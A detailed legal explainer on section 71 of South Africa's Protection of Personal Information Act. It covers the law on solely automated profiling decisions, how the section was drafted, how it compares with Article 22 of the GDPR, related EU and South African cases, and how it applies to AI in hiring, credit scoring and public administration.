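# Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act: automated decisions and the Information Regulator

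## The Act, the Regulator and the text of section 71

Section 71 of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (Act 4 of 2013), usually called POPIA, restricts decisions about people that are based entirely on automated profiling and have legal consequences or a substantial effect. A typical case is a loan application that a scoring program rejects without any bank employee looking at it. POPIA is the country's data protection law. It applies to both government departments and private companies, and an independent body, the Information Regulator (the Regulator), enforces it. The closest European counterpart to section 71 is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

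### The Act and the Regulator

POPIA is based on the right to privacy, which section 14 of the 1996 Constitution gives to everyone. Under the Act's preamble, that right includes protection against the unlawful collection, retention, dissemination and use of personal information. South African common law already treated unjustified collection of information about a person as a breach of privacy, as Alkalay notes in *The regulation of automated decision making and profiling*, a comparison of EU and South African law, but comprehensive protection came only with POPIA. Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, identifies a second constitutional basis in section 32, which entitles people to information that someone else holds when they need it to exercise or protect a right.

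The Act came into force in stages. The President assented to it on 19 November 2013, and the Government Gazette published it a week later. The definitions and the provisions setting up the Regulator commenced on 11 April 2014, but the Regulator only came into being in December 2016, when its first members took office. Most of the remaining provisions, including section 71, commenced on 1 July 2020. Responsible parties then had a year to make their processing comply, so enforcement started on 1 July 2021.

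Section 1 defines a *data subject* as the person to whom personal information relates. *Personal information* is information about a living, identifiable natural person (a human being) and, "where it is applicable", an existing, identifiable juristic person (a company or other entity with legal personality). The definition lists many examples, including financial and employment history, location information, online identifiers, biometric information and other people's opinions of the person. Credit scores and machine-made inferences are not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and a score attached to a named applicant plainly relates to that applicant.

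A *responsible party*, which the GDPR calls a "controller", is whoever determines, alone or with others, the purpose and means of processing personal information. An *operator* processes information for a responsible party under a contract or mandate. *Processing* is almost anything done with personal information, automatically or otherwise, including collecting, storing, linking and destroying it.

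POPIA protects juristic persons as well as natural persons, whereas the GDPR protects only natural persons. A small company is therefore a data subject under POPIA and can rely on section 71 if a supplier's software refuses it trade credit.

The Act leaves some words that matter to section 71 undefined, including "profile" and "solely". Section 3 defines "automated means" as equipment that can operate automatically in response to instructions for processing information, but only for the purposes of that section, which sets out where the Act applies. The Act covers responsible parties domiciled in South Africa, and those domiciled elsewhere that use means of processing in the country for more than passing information through it. Alkalay writes that POPIA applies only to processing within South Africa's borders, but section 3 places no such limit on a responsible party domiciled there. Section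 6 excludes some processing from the Act, including purely household activity, information that nobody can re-identify, and the judicial functions of the courts.

### What section 71 provides

The section has three subsections. The first contains the restriction, the second lists the exceptions, and the third sets the minimum content of one safeguard mentioned in the second.

Under subsection (1), a data subject "may not be subject to" a decision that meets three conditions together:

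- The decision has legal consequences for the data subject, or affects the data subject "to a substantial degree". Either is enough.
- It is based "solely" on the automated processing of personal information.
- That processing is "intended to provide a profile" of the data subject.

The subsection ends with examples of what a profile may concern: performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, personal preferences and conduct. The word "including" introduces them, so a profile of something else, such as a student's likely exam results, is not excluded merely because it is not listed. How much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated is disputed, as is the scope of the words about profiles.

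Subsection (2) lifts the restriction in two situations. The first is when the decision is taken in connection with the conclusion or execution of a contract, and either the data subject's request in terms of the contract has been met or the responsible party has taken "appropriate measures" to protect the data subject's legitimate interests. The second is when the decision is governed by a law or code of conduct that specifies such measures. A code of conduct is a set of binding rules for a sector, issued by the Regulator under Chapter 7 of the Act.

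Under subsection (2), a responsible party can rely on taking "appropriate measures" only for decisions connected with a contract. A paraphrase can easily lose this condition. Novazi lists three exceptions and gives "appropriate measures" a separate line, which suggests that a responsible party could automate any decision if it took such measures. An employer that uses software to rank its existing staff, for example, must show that the ranking is connected with a contract before its safeguards count under this exception.

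Subsection (3) requires the appropriate measures in a contract case to give the data subject an opportunity to make representations about the decision, that is, to contest or correct it. The responsible party must also provide enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing for the data subject to make those representations. The subsection refers only to the contract exception's second option. It does not mention decisions that met the data subject's request, or decisions under a law or code, which itself specifies the measures.

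The same protection appears in section 5, the Act's list of data subjects' rights. Paragraph (g) is a right "not to be subject, under certain circumstances," to a decision based solely on automated processing intended to provide a profile. It leaves out the requirement of legal consequences or a substantial effect, but it ends with the words "as provided for in terms of section 71", so it is hard to read as a wider right than section 71. Section 5(g) calls the protection a right, while section 71(1) is phrased as a ban, so each side in the argument over whether data subjects must object before they are protected can cite some of the Act's wording. Novazi cites the paragraph as "section 5(1)(g)", though section 5 has no numbered subsections.

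Section 71 is in Chapter 8, outside the eight general conditions for lawful processing in Chapter 3. A breach of it is still a ground for complaint to the Regulator, because section 73 specifically lists breaches of section 71 as interference with the protection of personal information.

### From Article 15 to section 71

The rule began in Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. It reached South Africa through the South African Law Reform Commission, the statutory body that proposes changes to the country's law. The Commission took up privacy and data protection in 2000 as its Project 124, and the project committee first met on 22 July 2002, according to its issue paper (South African Law Reform Commission, 2003). The Commission published *Privacy and Data Protection*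 as a discussion paper in October 2005 and as a final report in 2009.

The Commission had a practical reason to follow Europe, because the Directive allowed personal data to leave the EU only for countries with an "adequate level of protection". The Commission made meeting that standard an express objective. It gave the example of the 2010 football World Cup, saying that international airlines would not be able to send South Africa advance information about their passengers until the country could guarantee adequate protection.

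On automated decisions, the Commission relied on the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's 2001 article about Article 15. Bygrave divided profiling into two steps: inferring a set of characteristics about a person, and then treating the person in light of them. The Commission worried mainly about the second step, because a person loses any chance to influence the outcome if an institution bases its decision only on their "information shadow". It also noted a fear that officials would accept computer output as valid without investigating for themselves. It observed that Article 15 was unusual because it formally targets a type of decision, while most data protection rules concern the handling of information. In that respect it resembles the administrative law that governs decisions by the state, though the Commission expected it to affect private companies more.

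Responses to the Commission's proposals differed roughly by sector. The Internet Service Providers Association wanted affirmative consent, since IP addresses and cookies could be traced to a customer. The Credit Bureau Association wanted credit scoring allowed with the data subject's knowledge but without consent, and the police defended profiling as useful for planning operations. Nedbank accepted that many of the banking industry's automated processes for fraud detection, credit scoring and marketing would fall under the draft clause. Although this is only one large bank's reading of the draft, it suggests that credit scoring was understood as a central case from early on.

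The Commission considered marketing profiles ordinarily harmless and, as a compromise, recommended a ban on "unreasonable automated decision making", with exceptions where the data subject's legitimate interests were clearly protected. Neither the clause it drafted nor section 71 includes the word "unreasonable". The ban Parliament enacted depends on a decision's effect and how it is made, with no separate test of whether the decision is fair.

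Most of the wording that differs from the Directive seems to come from the Dutch Personal Data Protection Act of 2000. The Commission cited article 42 of that Act as an example of the same prohibition elsewhere, and its own first draft, clause 93 of the discussion paper, follows the English translation of the article almost phrase by phrase. The translation has "to a substantial degree" where the Directive has "significantly affects him", so the South African drafters more likely inherited a translator's synonym than chose "substantial" to set a higher or lower threshold. The Commission did make some changes to the Dutch article, which concerns processing meant to give a picture of aspects of someone's personality. It replaced "picture" with "profile", added "personal habits", and allowed codes of conduct as well as laws to authorise decisions.

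The clause changed again before it became section 71. The Parliament of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Bill* (2009) contained the Commission's revised version as clause 68.

| | Article 15 of the Directive (1995) | Clause 93, discussion paper (2005) | Clause 68 of the Bill (2009) | Section 71 of POPIA (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | "every person" | "no one may be subject to" | As in 2005 | "a data subject may not be subject to" |
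| Effect short of a legal one | "significantly affects him" | "to a substantial degree" | As in 2005 | As in 2005, with "it" added for juristic persons |
| Purpose of the processing | To evaluate "certain personal aspects" | To provide a profile of aspects of personality or personal habits | As in 2005 | To provide a profile "of such person", with seven examples |
| Duty to explain the logic | Not in this article | In all the excepted cases | Only within the appropriate measures for contract decisions | As in 2009 |

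The change in the last row has the largest practical effect. Under clause 93, a responsible party that relied on any of the exceptions had a separate duty to inform the data subject about the underlying logic. Clause 68 made that duty part of the appropriate measures for contract decisions and removed it from the other exceptions. The Commission did add a requirement that the information be sufficient to let the data subject make representations.

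Parliament worked on the Bill for four years. *Protection of Personal Information Bill* (2012), a progress note from the South African Human Rights Commission (SAHRC), dates the Bill's tabling to 25 August 2009. It describes several versions in committee before the National Assembly passed the Bill on 11 September 2012, with only the Inkatha Freedom Party (IFP) voting against. The 2009 text used the phrase "personality or personal habits", which the final Act replaced with a profile of the whole person and a list of examples. Section 5, which restates the rule as a right, was also added after the 2009 Bill.

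Four of the seven examples (performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct) come from the Directive. The other three (location, health and personal preferences) also appear in the GDPR's definition of profiling. The European Commission published its first draft of the GDPR in January 2012, while the South African committee was still revising the Bill, so the committee may have borrowed them. The pronouns also show signs of the late redrafting. Subsection (1) uses "him, her or it" throughout its description of the decision, but subsection (3) still refers to information relating to "him or her". This looks like an oversight rather than a decision to exclude companies, because it gives the entitlement to "a data subject", a term that includes them.

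The GDPR replaced the Directive on 25 May 2018. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter on Article 22 of the GDPR, treats Article 15 of the Directive as the direct predecessor of Article 22. Section 71 and Article 22 are therefore separate revisions of the same text, which is why lawyers compare them. POPIA also gives South African courts a reason to consider foreign law, because section 3 requires an interpretation that gives effect to the Act's purposes, one of which is to regulate processing "in harmony with international standards".

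Despite the shared ancestry, European rulings are a limited guide to section 71. According to the same chapter, Article 22 on its face protects people more strongly than Article 15 did. South Africa enacted POPIA in November 2013, more than two years before the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and Alkalay describes POPIA as resting to a significant extent on the older Directive. Where Article 22 departs from Article 15, a European ruling may depend on words that section 71 does not contain. The clearest difference is that section 71 keeps the Directive's requirement that the processing have an evaluative purpose, whereas Article 22 covers decisions based on automated processing "including profiling".

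## Which decisions section 71 covers, and how far it reaches AI systems

Section 71 does not mention artificial intelligence. It restricts decisions based on "automated processing", whether by a fixed scoring formula or a machine-learning model. *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws* (Davis and Trott, 2024) identifies section 71 as the only provision of POPIA that explicitly deals with processing by AI, and finds its wording broad and unclear. The section applies to a use of an AI system only if that use meets every test in subsection (1).

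| Test | Section 71(1) of POPIA | Article 22(1) of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "a decision" | "a decision" |
| Effect | "legal consequences", or an effect "to a substantial degree" | "legal effects", or "similarly significantly affects" |
| Automation | "based solely on the basis of the automated processing of personal information" | "based solely on automated processing" |
| Profile | Processing "intended to provide a profile of such person" | "including profiling" |

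### What counts as a decision

Neither law defines "decision". If a lender's own software refuses a loan, the refusal is plainly a decision. The decision is harder to locate when a credit bureau produces a score and a lender acts on it. The bureau can argue that it only supplied information, and the lender can argue that one of its employees decided. If both are right, nobody has taken a solely automated decision, even though the score settled the outcome.

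In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender draws strongly on the score. Alkalay describes the test as whether the profile has a "determining role", and notes that the company that generated the profile need not be the one that decides on the loan.

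The EU judgment does not bind South African courts, but they may well find it persuasive. Both provisions use the words "a decision" and "based solely", and POPIA's stated aim of harmony with international standards also favours a similar reading.

There are also arguments against following SCHUFA. Recital 71 of the GDPR, a non-binding explanatory paragraph, indicates that a decision "may include a measure", and POPIA has no equivalent. Section 71 also appears to treat the decision and the profile as separate things, and a credit bureau could object that SCHUFA merges them. This objection has some force, but accepting it would leave loan applicants unprotected whenever a lender bought its scores from a credit bureau, an odd result for a section that lists creditworthiness among its examples.

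### Legal consequences or a substantial effect

A decision has legal consequences if it changes someone's rights or legal position. According to Novazi, the EU's official guidelines on automated decisions give the right to vote, freedom of association and entitlement to social benefits as examples. Section 71 does not require the consequence to be bad. Approving a loan also has legal consequences, which would explain why subsection (2) needs an exception for decisions that met the data subject's request.

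A decision without legal consequences can still be covered if it affects the data subject "to a substantial degree". In Article 22 of the GDPR, the word "similarly" means that the effect must be comparable to a legal one. Section 71 has no such word, so one could argue that a somewhat smaller effect is enough. Novazi nevertheless suggests that both laws target effects comparable in weight to legal ones. On that view, decisions about jobs, credit and social benefits would qualify, while personalised shopping recommendations probably would not. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives similar examples, namely the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

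Novazi found no South African case law on the phrase, and asks whether the section's examples are a closed list of decisions that count as substantial. The examples describe the profile rather than the decision's effect. An automated assessment of someone's reliability can lead to a trivial decision or a serious one, so the list, which is also open, does little to set the threshold.

Novazi also asks whose view of the effect matters. Section 71 could apply to any decision that the data subject considered to have a major impact (a subjective test), or a court or the Regulator could judge the impact by an external standard (an objective test). Alkalay reads the EU guidelines as adopting a subjective test, and warns that under such a test data subjects may have to prove that the effect on them was significant.

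The wording of section 71 fits an objective test that takes account of the data subject's circumstances. The decision must affect "him, her or it", so the effect on the actual data subject matters. A refusal of R500 in store credit may hardly matter to one applicant but be serious for another. But "it" refers to juristic persons, and a company has no personal experience of a decision by which to measure the effect.

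Adjustments that are insignificant individually could together manipulate what a person thinks or chooses. Alkalay raises this concern about "ambient intelligence", meaning surroundings full of sensors and computers that adapt to the people in them. Alkalay notes that the EU guidelines do not acknowledge this possibility, and recommends that the Regulator consider cumulative effects when it gives guidance on the thresholds. Section 71(1) makes this difficult because it refers to "a decision" in the singular. A court could more easily treat a series of adjustments as one decision if a single system made them for a single purpose, such as repeatedly raising one customer's prices, than if they came from unrelated companies.

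### When a decision is "solely" automated

Novazi reads section 71 as excluding decisions with even minimal human intervention. On this reading, a bank could avoid the section by having an employee click "approve" on every result its software produces, which Novazi calls rubber-stamping. Novazi also cites Ben Green, who argues that human reviewers often fail to correct automated decisions because they lack the expertise, time or incentive to challenge them. The reviewer may then take the blame for an error they had little chance of catching.

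The wording does not require such a strict reading. Section 71 applies according to what a decision is "based" on, not who signed it. An employee who sees only a score and a button contributes nothing to that basis. However, "solely" is a strong word, and a court might hesitate to apply it where a person had the power to stop the decision. Davis and Trott find it unclear whether a decision would comply if a human reviewed and confirmed it after a machine had made it.

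The EU guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and not "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who must always follow the score lacks that authority, and one who may depart from it but cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong lacks the competence.

Both requirements concern what the reviewer is able to do, so an organisation could formally meet them even if its staff approved hundreds of cases an hour. It would help to know what else the reviewers looked at, how long they spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software. A low rate of disagreement would not prove much by itself, because the software might usually be right. Novazi proposes amending section 71 to define meaningful oversight and to require independent reasoning and the ability to override the automated result. South Africa currently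 has no official guidance on this point.

### Decisions without a profile

South African writers disagree about whether section 71 prohibits profiling itself. Yvonne Burns and Alida Burger-Smidt, in their 2018 commentary on the Act, argue that it "expressly prohibits the creation of a profile" by automated processing. On that reading, a retailer that built automated profiles of its customers would break the law even if it never used the profiles.

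Alkalay argues that section 71 bans only certain decisions based on profiles, and that other scholars have confused profiling, which draws inferences about people, with the decisions that may follow from it. The section's heading is "Automated decision making", and section 60, on codes of conduct, uses the same expression. The law firm Werksmans says that creating a profile could be extremely damaging, but still identifies the decision as what the Act prohibits.

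The text of section 71 supports Alkalay's reading. Under the section, a data subject "may not be subject to" a certain kind of decision, and the requirement that the decision have a legal or substantial effect would have no purpose if creating a profile were already unlawful. Profiling is still regulated, because it is a form of processing and must meet the Act's general conditions. If South African courts followed SCHUFA, producing a profile could itself count as a decision, but only where someone relied heavily on the profile.

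On Alkalay's reading, section 71 does not protect data subjects from automated decisions made without a profile. Alkalay gives the example of a camera system that measures a car's average speed over a distance and leads to an automatic fine. The fine is based on a measurement of what the driver did and involves no profile. It would involve one if the system assessed the driver's conduct over time and used that assessment to set the amount of the fine.

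Traffic fines may be outside POPIA altogether, because section 6 excludes processing by public bodies to detect or prove offences, to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards. The gap in section 71 is easier to see in a private case, such as an insurer's software cancelling a policy because one premium did not arrive. The cancellation has legal consequences and no human takes part, but it falls outside section 71 because the software has not evaluated the customer. Article 22 of the GDPR would cover this decision, subject to its exceptions, because the words "including profiling" make profiling one kind of automated processing and not a separate requirement.

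Much then depends on what counts as a profile. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation or behaviour. Alkalay's narrower working definition is the use of algorithms to discover correlations in large datasets and so produce "probabilistic knowledge". Under that definition, a simple scorecard whose points a bank employee chose might not create a profile. The broader meaning seems more likely, because POPIA does not require anything so sophisticated and the European rule behind section 71 dates from 1995.

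A dispute about social grants shows how fine the line can be between decisions that section 71 covers and those it doesn't. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a case in the High Court of South Africa, concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, a monthly payment of R370 to people without sufficient means. The South African Social Security Agency automatically checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. According to Gaertner's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, applicants lost the grant if the system assessed their income as above R624. The organisations that brought the case complained that the bank check could not distinguish income from other payments and double-counted money moved within a household.

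Gaffley (2026) explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* that the court struck down the regulations authorising the bank and database checks as unconstitutional. Gaffley is a director of the Global Center on AI Governance, which the Supreme Court of Appeal admitted as a friend of the court in the government's appeal. That court has heard the appeal and reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*.

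None of the orders the organisations asked for mentions POPIA, so the case is not a precedent on section 71, but its facts are a good test of the profile requirement. Adding up a month's deposits and comparing the total with R624 resembles the speed camera, which also measures something and applies a limit. However, the regulations used the bank check as a "proxy means test", treating deposits as evidence of whether a person could support themselves. This evaluates a person's economic situation, which is profiling under the GDPR's definition but probably not under Alkalay's, because the system does not look for correlations.

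### Three uses of AI

Section 71 applies most clearly when an employer uses a model to predict which job applicants will perform well, and the model rejects the rest without anyone reading their applications. A rejection will often affect an applicant substantially, and a prediction of performance or reliability is a profile. The trade publication ITEdgeNews describes the section as the POPIA provision most directly relevant to AI-driven decisions in human resources.

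If the model cuts 2,000 applications to 50 and the manager who makes the final appointment reads only those, the other 1,950 people have still received a solely automated decision. A filter that only removed applicants without a required driving licence would be different, because it would check a fact without evaluating anybody. The employer would have a weak argument that a model that outputs only "accept" or "reject" is not "intended to provide a profile". Such a model produces no score or description, but the purpose of the processing is still to evaluate the applicant, even if the evaluation remains inside the model.

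The second case is a credit score that a bank employee approves. The effect and the profile are easy to establish, so the dispute will be about "solely". If the employee examines the applicant's circumstances and can refuse to follow the score, section 71 probably does not apply to the bank's decision. If the employee approves whatever the software recommends, the involvement would be a token gesture under the EU guidelines, but Novazi's strict reading would still place the decision outside section 71. If the score comes from a credit bureau, a court could follow SCHUFA and treat the score itself as the decision, which would make the bureau answerable under section 71 even though the bank dealt with the applicant.

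The last case is an official who decides on a permit after reading an AI assistant's summary of the application. Section 71 will usually not apply, because the official makes the decision and a summary of the documents is not obviously intended to provide a profile of the applicant. The position changes if the assistant adds that the applicant seems unreliable and recommends refusal, and the official routinely follows such recommendations, because the output then works much like a score.

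An assistant that summarises a file without making a recommendation poses a less visible risk. An official who has not opened the file cannot know what the summary left out, and an omission may decide the case as surely as a low score would. The tests in section 71 do not deal well with this influence, because the official may have full authority to decide and may think carefully about what the summary includes. The Act's general conditions still apply, including the section 16 duty to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate.

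### Inferred, de-identified and group data

Section 71 applies only to the processing of personal information, and it is often unclear whether the data AI systems work with qualifies. Davis and Trott give the example of a system that infers a person's gender from their online shopping history. They conclude that POPIA does not address whether the inference is new personal information. They add that such inferences are only probable, so some will be wrong, and that people cannot control information they do not know exists.

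The Act gives more grounds for covering inferences than Davis and Trott suggest. Its open-ended definition of personal information can include them, and its definition of a "record" extends to material "subsequently derived" from information that a computer has produced or stored. For section 71, it often doesn't matter whether the inference itself counts as personal information. If a shop uses somebody's purchase history to profile them, the purchase history is already personal information. It does matter when a company buys an inference from someone else and bases its decision on that alone.

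Section 6 of POPIA excludes de-identified information only if it was de-identified "to the extent that it cannot be re-identified again". Under section 1, de-identifying information means deleting anything that could identify the person by "a reasonably foreseeable method", including by linking it to other information. Alkalay argues that POPIA does not protect data stripped of identifying details, even if someone could restore them, because the Act never defines "identifiable". This is difficult to reconcile with sections 1 and 6.

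Davis and Trott accept that these definitions help but point out that the threshold is uncertain. A company may be unable to re-identify its own data while a third party with better tools could easily do so, and the Act does not settle whose abilities count. They also ask whether AI has made re-identification so easy that it is now reasonably foreseeable for all data. If it has, very little information would remain outside POPIA.

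Alkalay sees the most serious gap in group profiles. A company can learn from the data of many unidentified people and apply the results to someone else. Suppose a lender uses a model to analyse properly de-identified records and finds that people in a certain suburb often default. POPIA does not cover that analysis. But when the lender uses the result to refuse a named applicant, it processes her address to assess her creditworthiness. Section 71 should apply because the lender is using the pattern to predict what she will do, though it could object that it has profiled the suburb and not "such person".

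The protection does not apply when the lender never deals with an identifiable person. If the lender used the same finding to stop advertising loans in the suburb, residents would lose an opportunity, but none of them would be the subject of a decision under section 71. Alkalay cites Mireille Hildebrandt and Bert-Jaap Koops, who expect most profiling in an age of ambient intelligence to be indirect and to use aggregated data about large groups. Alkalay proposes revising the international guidelines that data protection laws draw on, so that protection no longer depends on whether a person is identifiable.

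## When automated decisions are allowed and what the person is owed

### A ban or a right to object

If section 71 is a ban, a responsible party needs an exception before it automates a decision. If the section only gives a right to object, the responsible party can go ahead and needs an exception only if the data subject objects.

Novazi thinks the wording can be read as either a ban or a right to object. The phrase "not to be subject to" suggests that these decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies, but a "right" may be something its holder has to exercise. She prefers the ban because people often do not know that software has made a decision about them, and a right to object would let unlawful decisions stand until somebody noticed. She also suggests a "blended approach" that combines the ban with a power to contest decisions. That power adds little, since subsection (3) already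 lets some data subjects contest decisions the section permits.

Novazi's case for a right to object relies partly on a misquotation. She quotes section 71 as "shall have the right not to be subject to", but those words come from Article 22 of the GDPR. In POPIA, only section 5(g) calls this protection a right. Alkalay calls section 71 "clearly prohibitive" and sees no need for further analysis.

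Alkalay is probably correct that section 71 is a prohibition rather than a right to object. Section 11(3) of POPIA gives data subjects a separate right to object to certain processing, so Parliament could have worded section 71 the same way. Subsection (2) lists the situations in which the restriction does not apply, and a data subject's failure to object is not among them. The history also supports this reading. The South African drafters took most of their distinctive wording from the Dutch Act, and Alkalay lists the Netherlands among eight countries that treated the 1995 Directive's version of the rule as a prohibition, while the United Kingdom treated it as a right to object. In SCHUFA, the EU court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies without anyone invoking it, even though the article is worded as a right.

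Whether section 71 is a ban or a right to object matters most when nobody complains. Suppose an employer's software has rejected 300 job applicants, no exception applies, and none of the applicants realised that no person had read their application. The employer has breached the section 300 times if it is a ban, but not at all if it is a right to object.

### The three exceptions

The simplest exception applies when a decision is connected with a contract and the data subject's request "in terms of the contract has been met". It requires no safeguards, presumably because people who got what they asked for have little to contest. The phrase fits a loan application awkwardly, since the applicant does not yet have a contract. Article 15 of the Directive referred more clearly to a request "for the entering into or the performance of the contract". Section 71 also mentions the "conclusion" of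 a contract, so the exception very likely covers applications. It is less clear whether a request has been met when a customer asks for R50,000 and is offered R30,000.

If the request has not been met, the responsible party can still rely on the contract if it takes appropriate measures. The decision need only be "in connection with" the contract, whereas Article 22 requires it to be "necessary" for a contract between the data subject and the controller. A South African lender therefore does not have to show that it needed to automate the decision. Section 71 also does not specify who must be a party to the contract, so a credit bureau whose score counted as the decision could try to rely on the contract between the lender and the applicant, though it would have to take appropriate measures of its own.

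The remaining exception is for decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that specifies appropriate measures. A law that merely authorises the decision is not enough. POPIA does not list the measures such a law or code must contain. Leipsig (2024), in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*, points out that section 60(4) requires codes to specify appropriate measures for automated decisions but refers back to section 71, which gives no further guidance.

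Section 71(3) refers only to the second of the two contract options, but some commentators apply its duties more widely. Alkalay mentions only two exceptions, contracts where the request was met and decisions under a law or code, and applies section 71(3) to both, although the subsection refers to neither. Novazi treats giving people information about the logic behind a decision as a general requirement of section 71(3), read with other parts of the Act.

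The wider reading has some support in the text. Under paragraph (b), the measures must "require a responsible party" to provide information, which sounds more like a rule in a law or code than a lender's own procedure. But Parliament cross-referenced only one exception, and it is hard to read that as covering all three. A court could still use the section 71(3) duties as a guide when deciding whether a code's measures are "appropriate".

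A public body that has no contract with the person can use only the exception for laws and codes. It cannot rely on consent or on safeguards it has adopted on its own initiative. Much then depends on the legislation, as the dispute over the Social Relief of Distress grant shows. According to Gaffley, the regulations often treated the automated verdict as definitive, and rejected applicants could appeal only online. If section 71 covers these decisions, which is uncertain because of the profile requirement, the government would have to argue that an online appeal was an appropriate measure. The High Court's ruling, if it survives the appeal, would also remove the regulations that authorised the checks.

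The Promotion of Administrative Justice Act 3 of 2000 gives people dealing with public bodies some further protection. When administrative action materially and adversely affects someone's rights, the Act generally requires that they have an opportunity to make representations, and it lets them request written reasons. A public body would struggle to argue that this Act is itself a law specifying appropriate measures, because it covers administrative action in general and has no safeguards designed for automated decisions.

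### One loan application with two outcomes

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The lender's software gives her a credit score of 580, below the cut-off of 620, and refuses the loan without any employee seeing the application. This is a solely automated decision based on a profile of her creditworthiness. If the refusal affects her substantially, the lender needs an exception.

The lender has not met her request, so it must rely on appropriate measures or on a code of conduct. A court would probably hold that the contract exceptions can apply even though she and the lender never concluded a contract. The exception for requests that were met already covers approved applications, so the alternative of appropriate measures would be almost useless for loan applications if it did not cover refusals. If the lender relies on appropriate measures, it must let her make representations and explain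 enough of the logic for her to do so. Without a procedure for both, the refusal is unlawful even if her score was accurate.

Now suppose she scores 640 and the software approves the loan on the terms she asked for. Because the lender has met her request, it owes her nothing under section 71(3). She cannot use the subsection to find out why she came within 20 points of the cut-off.

The refused applicant can also rely on the National Credit Act 34 of 2005. Under section 62, a credit provider must, on request, tell a consumer in writing the "dominant reason" for refusing credit. If it relied on a credit bureau's adverse record, it must also name the bureau. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. But the lender might be able to give "your credit score was too low" as the dominant reason, in which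 case the applicant would not learn what to correct. Section 62 also does not require the lender to consider her reply.

### Representations and the underlying logic

Section 71(3) sets no deadline for hearing representations or explaining the logic, and prescribes no form for either. The timing must be inferred from the rest of the wording. The exception applies only if appropriate measures "have been taken", so the lender should have a procedure in place by the time it makes an automated decision. The representations are "about a decision", which suggests that they normally follow it. The explanation must reach the data subject before she makes her representations, because its purpose is to enable her to make them.

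The subsection does not expressly require anyone to reconsider the decision. Some duty to consider the representations seems implicit, because a lender that ignored them could hardly claim to have protected the data subject's legitimate interests. A requirement that a human reconsider the decision is harder to infer. If the applicant shows that her score includes someone else's unpaid account, the lender could delete the account and run the software again. This would correct the data, but it would not help a self-employed applicant who objected that the model itself treats irregular income as a sign of risk, because rerunning the model would produce the same result.

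The responsible party has the duty to explain even if another company built the software. *Testing the transparency gap in AI and data protection* (Davis and Hunter, 2022) describes a 2021 inquiry that found evidence of racial bias in South African medical schemes' payments to doctors. Two of the three schemes investigated could not explain how their algorithms worked, because they rented the software from an international provider. A lender in that position would struggle to provide the information required by section 71(3)(b), and without it could not rely on having taken appropriate measures.

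### Whether there is a right to an explanation

Novazi classifies explanations by their timing and content. Before a decision, a responsible party can only describe how its system works in general, for example which factors it uses. Afterwards, it can also explain the particular outcome. Novazi finds no explicit right to an explanation in POPIA, but argues that the duty to enable people to make representations may imply one. Alkalay calls the section 71(3) measures an "undeniable right to explanation" and praises POPIA for including something the GDPR lacks.

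The wording favours an explanation of the particular decision after it is made. The data subject must receive enough information about the processing of information "relating to him or her" to make representations. If a lender said only that it considers income, debts and payment history, the applicant could not discover that the software had counted someone else's account. But Alkalay overstates how widely the right applies. It covers only contract-related decisions that are allowed because appropriate measures are in place, so an applicant who is approved does not have it.

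The comparison with the GDPR has also changed. Alkalay relies on a 2017 argument by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi that the GDPR requires information about how a system functions but not the reasons for a specific decision. On 27 February 2025, the EU court took a different view in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). Novazi dates the judgment to March 2024 and gives it a different official citation.

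The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least sufficient reasons why it could not do so. Another court, responsible for enforcing that finding, asked the EU court what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

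The EU court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm would not be enough. The court said it might be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant that her score was 580, that one unpaid account had lowered it by 50 points, and that without the account she would have passed the cut-off of 620.

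A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The EU court also ruled out national laws that generally deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Section 71 of POPIA has no comparable procedure, and its subsection on underlying logic has no exception for trade secrets. A South African lender could argue that an explanation can be "sufficient" without revealing its full model. That will often be true, since the applicant needs to know what happened to her own data, not the weight of every variable.

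The judgment interprets Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to information about themselves and expressly includes the logic of automated decisions. The access right in section 23 of POPIA does not mention that logic, and a responsible party can refuse a request on grounds in the Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA). The judgment is therefore more useful for interpreting section 71(3)(b) than for interpreting section 23, because section 71(3)(b) has a similar test of "sufficient information" and ties the explanation even more closely to the person's ability to respond.

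### How Article 22 differs

Article 22(2) to (4) of the GDPR contains its exceptions and safeguards.

| | Section 71 of POPIA | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | "In connection with" a contract, if the request was met or the responsible party took appropriate measures | "Necessary" for a contract between the data subject and the controller |
| Law | A law or code of conduct that specifies appropriate measures | EU or national law that authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures |
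| Consent | No exception | Explicit consent |
| Minimum safeguards | Representations and information about the logic, in contract cases that depend on appropriate measures | Human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest, in all contract and consent cases |
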